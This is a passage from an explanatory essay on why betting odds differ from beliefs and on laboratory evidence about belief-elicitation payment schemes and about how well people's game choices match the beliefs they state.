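In *Why Betting Odds and Credences Come Apart*, Rees traces such cases to agents who don't know which of several positions they occupy and may occupy more than one. He suggests that betting odds rather than beliefs guide rational action in these cases, and asks which of the two decision theory should start from.

A single formula covers most of these cases. Suppose a bet has size k₁ if the event happens and k₀ if it does not. An agent with belief p breaks even at the price c for which

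c/(1 − c) = p/(1 − p) × k₁/k₀.

The betting odds equal the odds the agent believes, multiplied by the relative size of the bet. The last row of the table comes from Schwarz, who considers a bet on heads that the seller cancels, with a full refund, in half the cases where the coin lands tails.

| Case | Belief in heads | Size after heads | Size after tails | Break-even price |
|---|---|---|---|---|
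| Forgery | 1/2 | 0 | 1 | 0 |
| Hallucination, both offers | 1/2 | 1 | 2 | 1/3 |
| Beauty on Sunday, planning to buy every time | 1/2 | 1 | 2 | 1/3 |
| Deal with refunds | 1/2 | 1 | 1/2 on average | 2/3 |

The formula also helps answer the objection that such cases refute the link between bets and beliefs. In Hallucination, the offer is real in three of the four equally likely possibilities, and the coin landed heads in one of those three. The price of 1/3 is therefore your belief in heads given that the offer is real. In Forgery that belief is zero, and in the deal with refunds it is 2/3. A price still reveals your belief in the event given that the bet counts. An observer who knows the relative sizes of winning and losing bets can correct for them. For example, someone who breaks even at a price of 1/3 has betting odds of 1 to 2. If losing bets are twice as large as winning ones, she believes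 the odds are 1 to 1.

### Money that is worth more in one outcome

The correction is much harder if the relative sizes depend only on the agent's preferences. The farmer described earlier values money twice as much in a drought. For her, the real size of the bet on a $1 drought ticket depends on the outcome, even though the dollar amounts are the same for everyone. The same formula applies, with k₁ as the value of a dollar in a drought and k₀ as its value in a good year.

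Suppose an observer finds that a farmer breaks even at 50 cents for such a ticket. All of the following farmers would do so.

| Belief in drought | Value of a dollar in a drought, if it is 1 in a good year | Expected value of winning 50 cents in a drought | Expected value of losing 50 cents in a good year |
|---|---|---|---|
| 20% | 4 | 0.2 × 4 × 0.5 = 0.40 | 0.8 × 1 × 0.5 = 0.40 |
| 33.3% | 2 | 0.33 | 0.33 |
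| 50% | 1 | 0.25 | 0.25 |
| 80% | 0.25 | 0.10 | 0.10 |

Offering more bets does not help. An arrangement that pays x dollars in a drought and y dollars in a good year has an expected utility of

p × k₁ × x + (1 − p) × k₀ × y.

The belief p appears only in the products p × k₁ and (1 − p) × k₀. If the observer doubles p, halves k₁ and adjusts k₀ to keep the second product the same, every arrangement keeps its value, so every choice stays the same. Bets at different odds can therefore narrow down a belief only if the observer already knows what the money is worth in each outcome.

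The currency of the bet can matter too. Suppose a dollar will buy 100 yen if an event happens and 200 yen if it does not. An agent gives the event a 50% chance and values yen equally in both cases. If the stakes are in yen, the agent will pay up to half the prize for a ticket. If they are in dollars, the agent will pay only up to a third, because each dollar won is worth half as many yen as each dollar lost. Both betting rates obey the laws of probability, and neither exposes the agent to a Dutch book. An observer who assumes that dollars have a constant value will infer a belief of 33.3%, while an observer who assumes that yen do will infer 50%.

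Seidenfeld, Schervish and Kadane conclude in *When Fair Betting Odds are not Degrees of Belief* (1990) that coherent odds need not measure belief, and that the methods of Ramsey, de Finetti and Savage are inadequate for measuring it. Savage's method derives both a probability and a utility from an agent's choices. It yields a single probability because it assumes that each prize has the same value in every state of the world, which the choices alone do not establish.

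Ramsey had seen part of the difficulty. His method starts from an "ethically neutral" proposition, one whose truth does not matter to the agent in itself. Suppose the agent prefers one prize to another but doesn't care which it gets if the proposition is true and which if it is false. Its degree of belief in the proposition must then be 1/2, which gives Ramsey a fixed point for measuring values and other beliefs. Elliott's *Ramsey without Ethical Neutrality* offers a new theorem in the same tradition that does not need such propositions. These methods defend the link between bets and beliefs by making stronger assumptions about preferences, so their reliability depends on those assumptions.

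An observer could also use outside evidence to estimate what money is worth to the farmer, such as how many extra hours she works for a given wage in drought years and in good ones. But this assumes an hour's work is equally unpleasant in both. Paying her to state a probability has the same problem, because her stake in the weather also distorts her report, as it did under the binarized rule.

### Rewards for holding a belief

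All the agents so far keep their beliefs and adjust their bets. In other thought experiments, the reward depends on the belief itself. In one well-known case, Emily sees a child playing in front of her. Ten more children, who can read her mind, wait in a summerhouse. If she is certain that the first child is there, each of the ten has a 50% chance of coming out. If she assigns zero probability to the first child being there, all ten come out.

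Suppose Emily wants her beliefs to be as accurate as possible, measured by total squared error. If she trusts her eyes, she has no error about the first child, but her best belief about each of the other ten is 50%, so her total error is 10 × 0.25 = 2.5. If she manages to believe that the first child is not there, she has an error of 1 for that child but can be certain and correct about the other ten. Denying what she plainly sees therefore lowers her total error to 1.

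Most people would call that belief irrational, so the case is a problem for philosophers who justify the rules of rational belief by expected accuracy. One reply is that beliefs are supposed to fit the world and actions to change it, so we should judge Emily's beliefs while holding fixed what the children do. This removes the advantage of ignoring her evidence. But choosing to acquire a belief is an action, and it can have a higher expected value than leaving one's beliefs alone.

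Rewarding someone for stating a belief doesn't necessarily change what they believe. A woman who thinks there is a 30% chance of rain can accept $10 to say the chance is 90%, and still refuse to pay 80 cents for a ticket that pays $1 if it rains.

Now suppose the $10 is for actually believing 90%, as confirmed by a perfect brain scanner, and she can take a pill that produces the belief. After taking it, she will buy ten of those tickets. By her original belief, they will lose her $5 on average, so she still expects to come out $5 ahead and has a good reason to take the pill. The pill gives her no evidence about the weather, but once she has taken it, her report of 90% is sincere and her bets agree with it. Comparing her bets with her reports would therefore not reveal that she had been paid.

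## Laboratory tests of payment schemes for honest reports

To test whether a payment scheme makes people report their beliefs honestly, economists need to know what those beliefs are, so they tell subjects the odds. If the experimenter announces that a computer has a 2 in 10 chance of picking a red urn, a subject who understands this should believe the chance is 20%. Any other report is a misreport, and the experimenter can measure its size. A belief created this way is called an induced belief.

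The design works only if subjects believe the odds they are told. Healy and Kagel, in *Testing Elicitation Mechanisms via Team Chat*, point out that a very easy question can make subjects suspicious, while a hard one leads them to make mistakes. Either way, a subject may honestly report a belief that the experimenter counts as wrong.

### Showing subjects how the binarized rule pays

In *Belief Elicitation and Behavioral Incentive Compatibility*, Danz, Vesterlund and Wilson (2022) used induced beliefs to test the binarized scoring rule, which pays in chances of a fixed prize so that attitudes to risk should not affect reports. In each of ten rounds, a computer picked a red or a blue urn. The screen showed the chance that the urn was red (20%, 30%, 50%, 70% or 80%), and subjects reported this chance on a slider. They then saw two balls from the chosen urn and gave a new report after each.

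The researchers told all 299 subjects, undergraduates in Pittsburgh, that their most accurate guess would give them the largest chance of winning an $8 prize. The groups differed only in what else they learned about the payments. The table shows how often the first report in a round differed from the stated odds.

| What subjects learned about the payments | Subjects | False reports at odds of 50% | False reports at other odds | Erring towards 50% | Erring towards the nearer extreme |
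|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Chances of winning for any report they considered | 60 | 24.6% | 52.8% | 28.3% | 17.2% |
| The same, plus a calculator for the overall chance | 59 | 21.6% | 39.8% | 16.9% | 16.4% |
| A short description of the procedure, without numbers | 60 | 19.6% | 27.8% | 10.8% | 13.1% |
| No details | 60 | 23.7% | 20.3% | 5.8% | 10.8% |

(The last two columns are shares of all reports at odds other than 50%. They leave out reports on the wrong side of 50%.)

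Subjects who saw the chances of winning misreported 52.8% of the time when the odds were not 50%. Only 15% of them reported the stated odds in all ten rounds, compared with 50% of those who saw no details. Slips with the slider don't explain all of the misreporting, since the average false report was about 17 percentage points off and ignoring errors of up to five points only lowers the rate to 40.6%.

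The strongest evidence for a pull towards 50% comes from comparing the groups. Errors in that direction fell from 28.3% of reports to 5.8% when subjects saw no details, while errors towards the nearer extreme did not change significantly. Within the group that saw the chances of winning, the difference between the two error rates is only marginally significant (p = 0.058).

The payment scheme may explain why people drift towards 50%. When the probability is 80%, lowering the report to 70% makes the chances of winning under the two urns more equal and reduces the overall chance by only one percentage point. A report of 50% gives a 75% chance of the prize whichever urn the computer picked. One subject wrote afterwards that staying at 50% was "my best chance of making the most money". This is wrong, because an honest report wins 84% of the time when the probability is 80%. Others said they were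 being cautious, but subjects who were more risk-averse in a separate task were no more likely to misreport.

Danz and colleagues roughly estimate that 38% of the false reports at odds other than 50% came from the task itself, since these also occurred when subjects saw no details of the incentives. About 25% came from subjects' failure to combine the two chances of winning into one, which the calculator did for them, and the remaining 37% came from something else about the incentives.

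A fifth group of 60 subjects began without details but learned after each round what chance of winning their reports had given them. False reports rose from 21.7% in the first two rounds to 34.2% in the last two. At odds other than 50%, only 8.7% of reports in the last two rounds erred towards 50%, while 27.5% erred towards the nearer extreme. These figures give little support to the researchers' view that the rise is further evidence of subjects shifting their reports towards 50%.

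The pattern was similar, though weaker, when subjects had to work out the probability from the balls they saw. When the correct answer was well away from both 50% and certainty, 11.6% of reports were exactly 50% among subjects who saw the chances of winning, compared with 2.9% among those who saw no details. The quadratic rule, which pays in money, also did worse when subjects saw the details. In an online test with 60 subjects per group, false reports at odds other than 50% rose from 25.6% to 39.2%.

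Such misreports can change a study's conclusions. Danz and colleagues repeated a well-known experiment on gender and competition, in which people add up numbers and choose between a fixed rate per answer and a tournament among four. The 142 participants analysed also stated their chances of coming first. Among those not given details of the payments for these reports, women put their chances 15 percentage points lower than men of the same ability did. The difference was 4 points, and not statistically significant, among those given the details. Adjusting for stated confidence cut the gender gap in tournament entry from 26 points to 15 in the group without details, but left it at 36 to 38 points in the group with details. A researcher who had only the reports from the group with details would conclude that confidence does not help explain why fewer women compete.

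### Two conditions for a scheme that works in practice

Danz and colleagues say that a scheme should be behaviourally incentive-compatible, meaning that real people, and not only the agents in a proof, do best in their own eyes by being honest. They propose two minimum conditions:

- Telling people about the incentives makes honest reports more common.
- Most people who choose directly among the incentives pick the option that the theory says is best.

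The binarized rule failed on the first count in the urn experiment. To check the second, the researchers removed the question about beliefs and asked 162 people to choose one of eleven pairs of lottery tickets. Each pair had a red and a blue ticket, with the same chances of winning as one possible report. Subjects knew that the red ticket had a 20% chance of counting in one decision and a 30% chance in the other.

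At 20%, just over half chose a pair with more equal chances than the best one, and another fifth chose a pair with less equal chances, so at least 70% missed the best pair. At 30%, at least 57% missed it. Nobody had told these subjects which pair was best, and choosing the neighbouring pair left them only one percentage point worse off. The result shows that people do not find the best option by looking at the payments, but this may be due as much to how little they lose by choosing a nearby pair as to a real preference for more equal chances.

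*Evaluating Behavioral Incentive Compatibility*, a later review by Danz, Vesterlund and Wilson (2024), concludes that the most popular ways of paying people to report their beliefs are not behaviourally incentive-compatible and discourage honesty.

Awkwardly for researchers, the most accurate reports came from subjects who knew least about the payments. Those subjects cannot have been responding to the formula, so they presumably trusted the statement that accuracy pays, or simply preferred to give the right answer. The proofs still matter, because researchers can only make that statement truthfully if the scheme does reward honesty. Pęski and Stewart make the same point about questions that accompany another task. They expect less distortion if experimenters advise subjects to treat each task in isolation, but this advice is honest only when the experimenter can pay for the answer without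 changing the subject's choice in the other task.

Danz and colleagues are themselves uneasy about hiding the incentives. They suggest asking for less precise answers, which allows simpler and stronger rewards. For example, if a theory predicts that someone will act differently once their belief passes 30%, it may be enough to ask whether their belief is above 30%.

### Pairs of subjects who explain themselves

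In earlier tests, the binarized rule outperformed the quadratic rule, both in Hossain and Okui's original experiments and in a later comparison by other researchers. Healy and Kagel list nine experiments that compared ways of eliciting beliefs. In none of them did the binarized rule or the price list, in which subjects choose between a bet and a series of known chances, do worse than a different method. These results are compatible with those from Pittsburgh, because a rule can do better than the quadratic rule and still produce more false reports when people see how it works.

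Healy and Kagel's own experiment is harder to reconcile. Subjects answered eleven questions alone and eleven in pairs, and each pair used a chat window to agree on an answer. The chats gave some evidence of what subjects believed and why they reported something else. Each subject faced only one scheme. The price list was used for 122 subjects, the binarized rule for another 122, and 63 saw no details of the payments. Another 60 faced a version of the linear rule described earlier, which rewards exaggeration. The table shows the share of correct answers to the two easiest questions.

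| Question | Price list | Binarized rule | No details | Linear rule |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 12 in 20 chance of red, alone | 91.7% | 96.6% | 92.1% | 89.8% |
| 12 in 20 chance of red, in pairs | 94.8% | 100% | 96.4% | 100% |
| Coin toss, alone | 91.5% | 84.8% | 93.7% | 79.7% |
| Coin toss, in pairs | 98.3% | 93.1% | 100% | 100% |

Misreports were rare, and hiding the payments made no consistent difference. But subjects made many mistakes on harder questions. When they updated a probability after two draws from a jar, more than 93% of pairs got the answer wrong under every scheme, as did every pair that was not shown the payment details. Healy and Kagel attribute these errors to confusion.

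Two people independently read the chats and looked for attempts to game the payments. Under the binarized rule, 16 of the 61 pairs experimented with the display that showed their chances of winning, and 8 submitted an answer different from the belief they had stated. Under the price list, 3 of the 61 pairs experimented and 3 submitted a different answer. None of the 31 pairs without details did either. Subjects mostly turned to the display when they had little idea of the answer. One pair thought that 90% or 95% of students at another university would know the capital of Australia, then saw a higher chance of winning at 100 and entered that.

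Under the linear rule, a subject who believes 60% has the best chance of winning by reporting 100%. (At a belief of 50%, every report wins half the time, so the coin toss doesn't test this rule.) Yet only two of the roughly 60 individuals reported 100%, and every pair reported 60%. People mostly told the truth even though lying would have given them a better chance of winning. Healy and Kagel suggest that subjects dislike lying and are not very sensitive to incentives. If so, the high rate of honest reports under the binarized rule is not good evidence that its incentives work.

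### How far the results conflict

The two experiments disagree less than their headline figures suggest. The answers to Healy and Kagel's easy questions about probabilities were 50% and 60%, so there was little room for reports to be pulled towards the centre. Danz and colleagues found most of their false reports at odds of 20%, 30%, 70% and 80%. At odds of 50%, which both experiments covered, individuals under the binarized rule misreported 24.6% of the time in Danz and colleagues' Pittsburgh experiment and 15.2% of the time in Healy and Kagel's.

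Some of the remaining difference does not come from incentives. At 50%, subjects without details still misreported 23.7% of the time in Pittsburgh, compared with 6.3% in the other experiment. Healy and Kagel suspect the Pittsburgh screen. Its slider makes it easy to give an inexact answer, the stated odds may have been too small to notice, and the chances of winning kept changing as subjects moved the cursor. Only subjects who received full details saw these changing chances, so they could explain why details made reports worse. The slider alone can't explain this, since every group in Pittsburgh used it.

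Healy and Kagel also ran an online version of the Pittsburgh task with about 100 people in each of five groups, and report that the results depend on the interface. They changed several things at once, including the type of participant, how participants entered answers, the illustrations and the payment size, so it's not clear which change mattered. They ask readers not to say that the Pittsburgh paper fails to replicate.

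Agyeah, Samad and Trujano-Ochoa (2025), in *Replication Report of "Belief Elicitation and Behavioral Incentive Compatibility"*, confirmed the bias towards the centre by reanalysing the data from the original experiments. Their work shows that the result holds under other analyses of those data, but not that it would appear with new subjects or a different screen. Lehmann (2025), in *Replication*, registered a new test with questions about the UK National Lottery, but recruited only 8 people at a conference where he had hoped to recruit 140.

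The two groups give fairly similar practical advice. Healy and Kagel recommend the price list, with the mechanism explained in the instructions but no payment details on the screen where subjects answer. Danz and colleagues found that a short description without numbers did little harm. Resolving the disagreement would require an experiment that varies the screen and the payment details separately, with odds far from 50%, and nobody has yet reported one.

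### Paid reports against plain questions

If the formula does not make people more honest, it may not be worth paying for reports at all. The evidence on whether payment improves reports is mixed. Danz and colleagues cite three studies in which people paid for accuracy gave better reports than people who were not. Healy and Kagel cite Armantier and Treich (2013), who found that the quadratic rule outperformed unpaid questions, and an earlier study that found no difference. They add that unpaid answers tend to be noisier and are more often a default such as 50%. Charness, Gneezy and Rasocha's survey of the field, *Experimental methods* (2021), concludes that complex methods do not systematically outperform simply asking.

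Banko-Ferran, Burdea and Woon (2026), in *A Horserace of Methods for Eliciting Induced Beliefs Online*, compared the binarized rule, the Becker-DeGroot-Marschak method and unpaid questions. Both paid methods took participants more time and effort. The binarized rule led to systematically larger errors than unpaid questions, and the Becker-DeGroot-Marschak method also reduced accuracy, but by less. People who were good at reasoning about probabilities made fewer errors under the Becker-DeGroot-Marschak method, but not under the binarized rule. According to a summary from the researchers' network, *Do We Need Complex Incentives for Belief Elicitation Online?*, participants who found the Becker-DeGroot-Marschak method difficult often put in more effort and became more accurate as a result.

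*Online Belief Elicitation Methods* (Burdea and Woon, 2021), an earlier online comparison by two of the same researchers, found no difference in average accuracy for induced beliefs, where the experimenter supplies the odds. The new study is therefore a somewhat stronger case against the binarized rule, but both support the view that payment adds little for beliefs of this kind.

This setting is narrow, however, because a subject who knows the odds has no reason to lie and needs little effort to answer. The weather forecaster with a kickback has a strong reason to lie, and someone predicting an election needs to do research. We can learn little from experiments with urns about whether an unpaid question would work for either of them.

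Hiding the formula does not guarantee that reports match beliefs, either. In *Compressed Beliefs*, Zihlmann (2026) paid 104 subjects by the binarized rule but told them only that accuracy would maximise their expected earnings. Subjects knew the chance that a computer had picked urn A, saw a ball from the chosen urn and reported how likely that urn was to be A. Half of the problems had one other urn, B. The other half split B into two identical urns, which left the correct answer unchanged. The average report for A was 50% with two urns and 46% with three.

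Zihlmann attributes this to people partly falling back on treating all the listed options as equally likely. Splitting the urn lowers this default from 50% to 33%, and reports moved by about a quarter of that difference. He found a larger effect when he asked 101 people about their rank in a group of four. Those who stated their chances of coming first or not first gave first place 38% on average, while those who divided 100% among the four ranks gave it 22%.

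In Pittsburgh, subjects who were not given payment details showed no such pull when they reported odds shown on the screen. Zihlmann's subjects had to work out an answer or judge their own ability, so they had more reason to be unsure. His results suggest that some apparent misreporting comes from uncertainty about what number to give, which better incentives would not remove.

### Experiments on hedging

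Subjects who report 50% to secure a 75% chance of the prize are hedging within a single payment scheme. They could also hedge between an action and a report, as in the earlier example of a bet and a guess. Blanco and colleagues tested whether people do this by comparing the usual design, which pays subjects for both tasks, with one that removes the opportunity to hedge.

The 2008 version of their study found no hedging in a sequential prisoner's dilemma, a game in which one player decides whether to cooperate and the other then responds. The published version reports that hedging is not a major problem unless the opportunity to hedge is very prominent. When subjects could easily see how to hedge and had strong incentives to do so, many did. Some also expected other players to hedge and changed their own actions accordingly, so an observer could misread the choices of players who were not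 hedging.

These results fit Healy and Kagel's finding that few people look for ways to exploit a payment rule. They also mean that the risk of hedging depends on how obvious the task makes the opportunity. An agent with square-root utility should hedge either way, but many people apparently need to notice the opportunity first. Clearer instructions about payments could therefore increase hedging, much as giving people details of the binarized rule increased false reports.

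In theory, an agent that dislikes unknown odds can still hedge when one question is chosen at random for payment, because the random choice can remove its uncertainty about the odds. Healy and Samantha Stelnicki tested whether subjects realise this and found that they do not.

Paying for reports can also affect actions for reasons unrelated to hedging. Pęski and Stewart describe an experiment by Rutström and Wilcox (2009) in which rewards for accurate beliefs changed how people played a repeated game. This may have happened because the rewards made players think differently about the game, rather than because players gained from combining the two payments. A difference between paid and unpaid groups therefore does not prove that subjects were hedging.

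### Misreporting without a motive to deceive

An induced-belief experiment measures how far a report is from the odds the experimenter announced. Sincerity depends on how far the report is from the subject's own belief, which may differ from those odds. Danz and colleagues say they use the word "false" for clarity and do not assume that every subject understood the stated odds to be the true ones.

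One of Healy and Kagel's pairs gave a false report without acting strategically. When asked about a coin toss, one partner insisted that heads was always more likely and wanted to answer 60%. The other knew this was wrong, and they settled on 55%, which neither believed. If the first partner had answered alone, 60% would have been a sincere report, but the experimenters would still have counted it as an error.

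Subjects may deliberately misreport their beliefs without trying to mislead anyone. Suppose a subject believes 80% but reports 50% to make the two chances of winning equal. The experimenter already knows the odds, and the subject would gain nothing from misleading them, because the payment depends only on the report, the urn and the random draw.

Subjects' own accounts suggest that many did not think they had misreported. In the Pittsburgh group that saw the chances of winning, 70% agreed afterwards that they had always given their most accurate guess, yet only 15% had reported the stated odds in every round. At least 55% of the group therefore gave at least one false report but still described their reports as accurate. Some may have been hiding a deliberate false report, but others may have forgotten a mistake or thought that a cautious number was their best guess.

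## Laboratory games that compare choices with stated beliefs

When people form their own beliefs, economists compare their reports with their actions, because there are no announced odds to check the reports against. Subjects play a game for money and state how likely they think their opponent is to make each possible move. The experimenter then checks whether the subject chose the best response, which is the action with the highest expected payoff given the stated belief.

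### A game with three actions

In the game below, you choose a row while an opponent chooses a column. Each cell shows your points first and your opponent's second.

| Your action | Left | Centre | Right | Your expected points at beliefs of 60%, 20% and 20% | Your expected points if all three moves are equally likely |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Up | 7, 4 | 1, 5 | 4, 3 | 5.2 | 4.0 |
| Middle | 3, 7 | 6, 3 | 6, 4 | 4.2 | 5.0 |
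| Down | 5, 6 | 5, 2 | 2, 5 | 4.4 | 4.0 |

Suppose you say that your opponent will choose Left with probability 60%, and Centre and Right with probability 20% each. Your best response is Up, which earns 0.6 × 7 + 0.2 × 1 + 0.2 × 4 = 5.2 points on average. Middle earns 1 point less on average.

The experimenter sees the mismatch but not the reason for it. Middle would maximise your own expected points if you gave Left less than about a 47% chance and divided the rest evenly between Centre and Right, as you would if you thought all three moves were equally likely. Or you may care about your opponent, who expects 5.6 points if you choose Middle and 4.0 if you choose Up. If you value each of your opponent's points at 0.7 of your own, Middle is worth 8.12 to you and Up is worth 8.0.

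### From three quarters to about half

Nyarko and Schotter (2002), in *An Experimental Study of Belief Learning Using Elicited Beliefs*, had 28 students play a game with two actions, Green and Red, 60 times against the same opponent. Before each round, subjects wrote down how likely they thought the opponent was to choose each colour. The best response changed when the stated chance of Green crossed 40%. Subjects chose the best response to their stated beliefs about 75% of the time.

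Subjects' stated beliefs predicted their own choices better than beliefs inferred from the opponent's past moves. When Nyarko and Schotter assumed instead that subjects expected the opponent's last move again, or the average of all earlier moves, the best response matched only about 55% of choices. However, the stated beliefs predicted the opponent's moves slightly worse than the simple average did. Subjects earned $4.26 for their reports and would have earned $4.43 by reporting the average. Some subjects may have picked an action for another reason and then stated a belief that justified it. That reason was probably not the opponent's average past play, because many actions fitted the stated belief but not the average.

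In *Stated Beliefs and Play in Normal-Form Games*, Costa-Gomes and Weizsäcker (2008) gave subjects 14 different games with three actions per player. On average, subjects failed to best respond to their own stated beliefs in almost half of the games, so they were much less consistent than Nyarko and Schotter's subjects. They also lacked the long experience of one opponent that Nyarko and Schotter's subjects had.

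Pedro Rey-Biel suspected that the choice of games was partly responsible for the mismatch between choices and stated beliefs. In an early version of his study, *Equilibrium Play and Best Response to (Stated) Beliefs in Constant Sum Games*, 80 students each played ten games with three actions. The two players' payoffs always added up to £12, so giving the opponent an extra pound cost a player exactly a pound. Anyone who cares more about their own money than about the opponent's should then choose as a selfish player would, which removes concern for the opponent as a reason for a mismatch. Subjects best responded to their stated beliefs 73% of the time. The published version, *Equilibrium play and best response to (stated) beliefs in normal form games* (Rey-Biel, 2009), reports 67% over ten games, some of which lacked this constant-sum structure.

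Alempaki, Colman and colleagues (2019), in *Investigating the failure to best respond in experimental games*, tried to make best responding as easy as possible. For each of eight three-action games, 100 subjects first ranked the possible pairs of payoffs and predicted how many of ten opponents would choose each action. Both answers stayed on the screen while the subjects chose their own action. They best responded only 54% of the time.

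### What separates the high rates from the low

Part of the difference arises because someone who picks at random will choose the best response half the time with two actions but only a third of the time with three. The last column of the table adjusts for this by assuming that subjects best respond in some share of their choices and pick at random in the rest. The figure for Costa-Gomes and Weizsäcker comes from a list of seven studies in Wolff and Folli's *Why Is Belief-Action Consistency so Low?*, which also reports their own experiment with four actions.

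| Study | Actions per player | Best responses | Expected from random choice | Implied share of deliberate best responses |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Nyarko and Schotter | 2 | 75% | 50% | 50% |
| Rey-Biel, published version | 3 | 67% | 33% | 51% |
| Wolff and Folli | 4 | 68% | 25% | 57% |
| Alempaki and colleagues | 3 | 54% | 33% | 31% |
| Costa-Gomes and Weizsäcker | 3 | 52% | 33% | 28% |

The adjustment is crude, since real mistakes are not random picks, but it removes the apparent lead of Nyarko and Schotter's subjects. It does not explain why the last two studies are so far below the others. Even in games with only two actions, the consistency rate in Wolff and Folli's list ranges from 57% in a study by Ivanov to 89% in one by Manski and Neri.

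The structure of the game seems to matter more. In eight of the ten games in Rey-Biel's early version, a player can find the solution by repeatedly crossing out actions that are worse than another action whatever the opponent does. Subjects best responded in roughly 70% to 85% of cases in these games, but only about half the time in the other two. Alempaki and colleagues chose games without an obvious solution and found best-response rates from 42% to 68%.

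The constant-sum design probably explains less of Rey-Biel's higher rate of best responses to stated beliefs than the comparison with Costa-Gomes and Weizsäcker suggests. Wolff and Folli list Rey-Biel's published rates as 69% for constant-sum games and 65% for the others. Rey-Biel also used payoffs in small whole numbers of pounds and asked how many of ten opponents would choose each action, which may be easier than stating probabilities. But Alempaki and colleagues did both too and still found a rate of 54%.

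Alempaki and colleagues found that subjects often missed the best response when the actions had similar expected payoffs, but did so less often as the difference, and so the cost of a mistake, grew. In Nyarko and Schotter's game, a player who believed there was a 45% chance of Green gave up only a quarter of a point, or 1.25 cents, by choosing the wrong colour. Small losses don't fully explain the mistakes, however, because Alempaki and colleagues' subjects gave up an average of £2 in expected payoff when they missed the best response, in games where no payoff was above £10.

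Attitudes to risk or to the opponent do not fully explain the mismatch between choices and stated beliefs either. In Alempaki and colleagues' study, an average of 54% of choices fit the subject's stated beliefs, and allowing for risk aversion did not change this figure. Using each subject's own ranking of the payoff pairs, which could reflect a dislike of unequal outcomes, raised it to 57%. Among the 44 subjects whose rankings showed such a dislike, it rose from 54% to 61%.

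### Thinking harder about beliefs than about actions

Costa-Gomes and Weizsäcker concluded that subjects saw the games differently when playing than when stating beliefs. Stated beliefs showed deeper strategic thinking than actions did. In an earlier version of the paper (2004), they suggested that subjects paid more attention to the opponent's incentives when stating beliefs.

In the example game, a player who looks only at her own points may treat the opponent's moves as equally likely and choose Middle. If the experimenter then asks what the opponent will do, she looks at the opponent's points and notices that Left gives the opponent the most points on average. She sincerely reports 60% for Left, but she did not use that belief when she chose Middle.

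Rey-Biel's early version contains some evidence for this account. When subjects departed from the action that standard game theory predicts, 60% of their choices were best against an opponent equally likely to make any move, but only about 6% of the stated beliefs gave every move the same probability. Costa-Gomes and Weizsäcker also fitted a statistical model that allowed for random error in decisions, and they still rejected the hypothesis that actions and stated beliefs came from the same expectations.

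If subjects neglect the opponent until someone asks, asking first should make their actions match their beliefs better. Alempaki and colleagues' experiment is a good test of this, and the prompting had no clear effect. Their subjects chose much as 94 others did who played the same games without the preparatory tasks. On average, subjects gave a 52% chance to the move that would be best for an opponent who did no strategic thinking. But with their own forecasts in front of them, they chose the best reply to that move only 41% of the time. So people may form a sensible belief and still not use it, perhaps because combining three probabilities with nine payoffs is hard.

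### Beliefs that change from one moment to the next

A mismatch can also arise because a subject acted on a different belief from the one they reported. Friedman and Ward (2020), in *Stochastic Choice and Noisy Beliefs in Games*, asked subjects for their beliefs about the same game five times, without telling them anything about how others had played. On average, a subject's highest and lowest answers were 23 percentage points apart.

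Subjects had no new information to learn from, and their answers typically showed no trend. When a subject stated a higher probability for a move, she was more likely to choose the action that did well against it, so the variation in answers was not just careless typing. Friedman and Ward then calculated how subjects would have played without the variation in their beliefs, and how they would have played without errors in acting on those beliefs. The two calculations came about equally close to actual play, which suggests that both kinds of noise matter.

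Wolff and Folli explain such variation with a model in which a person is unsure of her own probability, so she draws one from a range of plausible values each time she needs a belief. Every draw is 50% for a fair coin, but for a football match with an injured star player, she might think 60% when she accepts a bet and 33% on the way home, although she has learned nothing in between.

Suppose that in the example game, your draws for Left are spread evenly between 40% and 80%, and you always divide the rest equally between Centre and Right. One draw in six is below the threshold of about 47%, where Middle becomes the best choice. If you make one draw for your action and another for your report, they will fall on opposite sides of the threshold with probability 2 × 1/6 × 5/6, or about 28%. You would then best respond to your stated belief only about 72% of the time, even though every report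 was honest and every action was the best response to the belief behind it.

Before they turned to this model, Wolff and Folli expected people with more information to be more consistent. Their 55 participants chose one of four labelled boxes in each of 24 tasks and won €7 if a randomly selected person from an earlier experiment had chosen a different box. Before choosing, they saw between 0 and 360 of the earlier choices. Participants best responded about 68% of the time, and more information did not raise the rate.

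The model can explain this surprising result, because information makes a person more certain when it agrees with her expectations but can make her less certain when it contradicts them. Wolff and Folli separated the two cases using an approximate measure of agreement and found both effects, which had cancelled out on average. Because they developed the model after seeing these data, their two follow-up experiments are a better test. In one, participants stated their beliefs again after a seven-second pause. Their answers often changed, and the model predicted when they would change. The other gave further evidence that people who are less certain of their beliefs act on them less consistently. Across the data, the link between uncertainty and inconsistency remained after the researchers accounted for the cost of mistakes.

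Noise cannot explain all the mistakes, because some lean in one direction. In one version of Friedman and Ward's game, going up earns 80 points if the opponent goes left, and going down earns 20 points if the opponent goes right. Both earn nothing otherwise. Going up has the higher expected value when the chance of left is above 20%, the same threshold as for a bet at 4:1 odds. For a subject who believes that chance is 30%, going up is worth 24 points on average and going down only 14, but going up earns nothing 70% of the time. In an earlier version of the paper, Friedman and Ward (2019) report that for some beliefs where the better action was also more likely to earn nothing, subjects chose the worse action more often than not. Ordinary risk aversion can't explain this, since the points were chances of winning a prize. Subjects behaved as if each additional point was worth less to them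 than the one before. An observer who assumed that every point was worth the same to them would infer beliefs different from the ones they stated.

### Asking for beliefs can change play

All of these tests assume that subjects would have played the same way if nobody had asked about their beliefs. In *Stated Beliefs Versus Inferred Beliefs*, Rutström and Wilcox (2008) tested this assumption with a game whose payoffs were lopsided for one player. That player could win $3.80 by going up if the partner went left, or 20 cents by going down if the partner went right. Going up had the higher expected payoff if the chance of left was above 5%.

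Pairs of subjects played 36 rounds together. In 40 pairs, nobody was asked about beliefs. In another 46, subjects guessed their partner's next move without payment, and in a further 46 they stated a probability and earned money for accuracy under the quadratic rule. Paying for accurate beliefs changed play, but only among the players with the lopsided payoffs. Models in which players learn from their partner's past moves fitted those players' choices better when they were paid for accuracy. According to the published version of *Stated beliefs versus inferred beliefs*, the change occurred only in the early rounds. Rutström and Wilcox suggest that the large payoff attracts players almost automatically, and that having to forecast the partner's move makes them stop and think.

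If asking people for their beliefs makes them act on those beliefs more consistently, people who aren't asked may be even less consistent than the experiments show. But Nyarko and Schotter found no such effect, and Costa-Gomes and Weizsäcker's estimates of it were mostly insignificant. Rey-Biel's early version found no difference between subjects who stated their beliefs before choosing and those who stated them afterwards, although some of its comparisons had only ten subjects per group and could easily have missed a difference.

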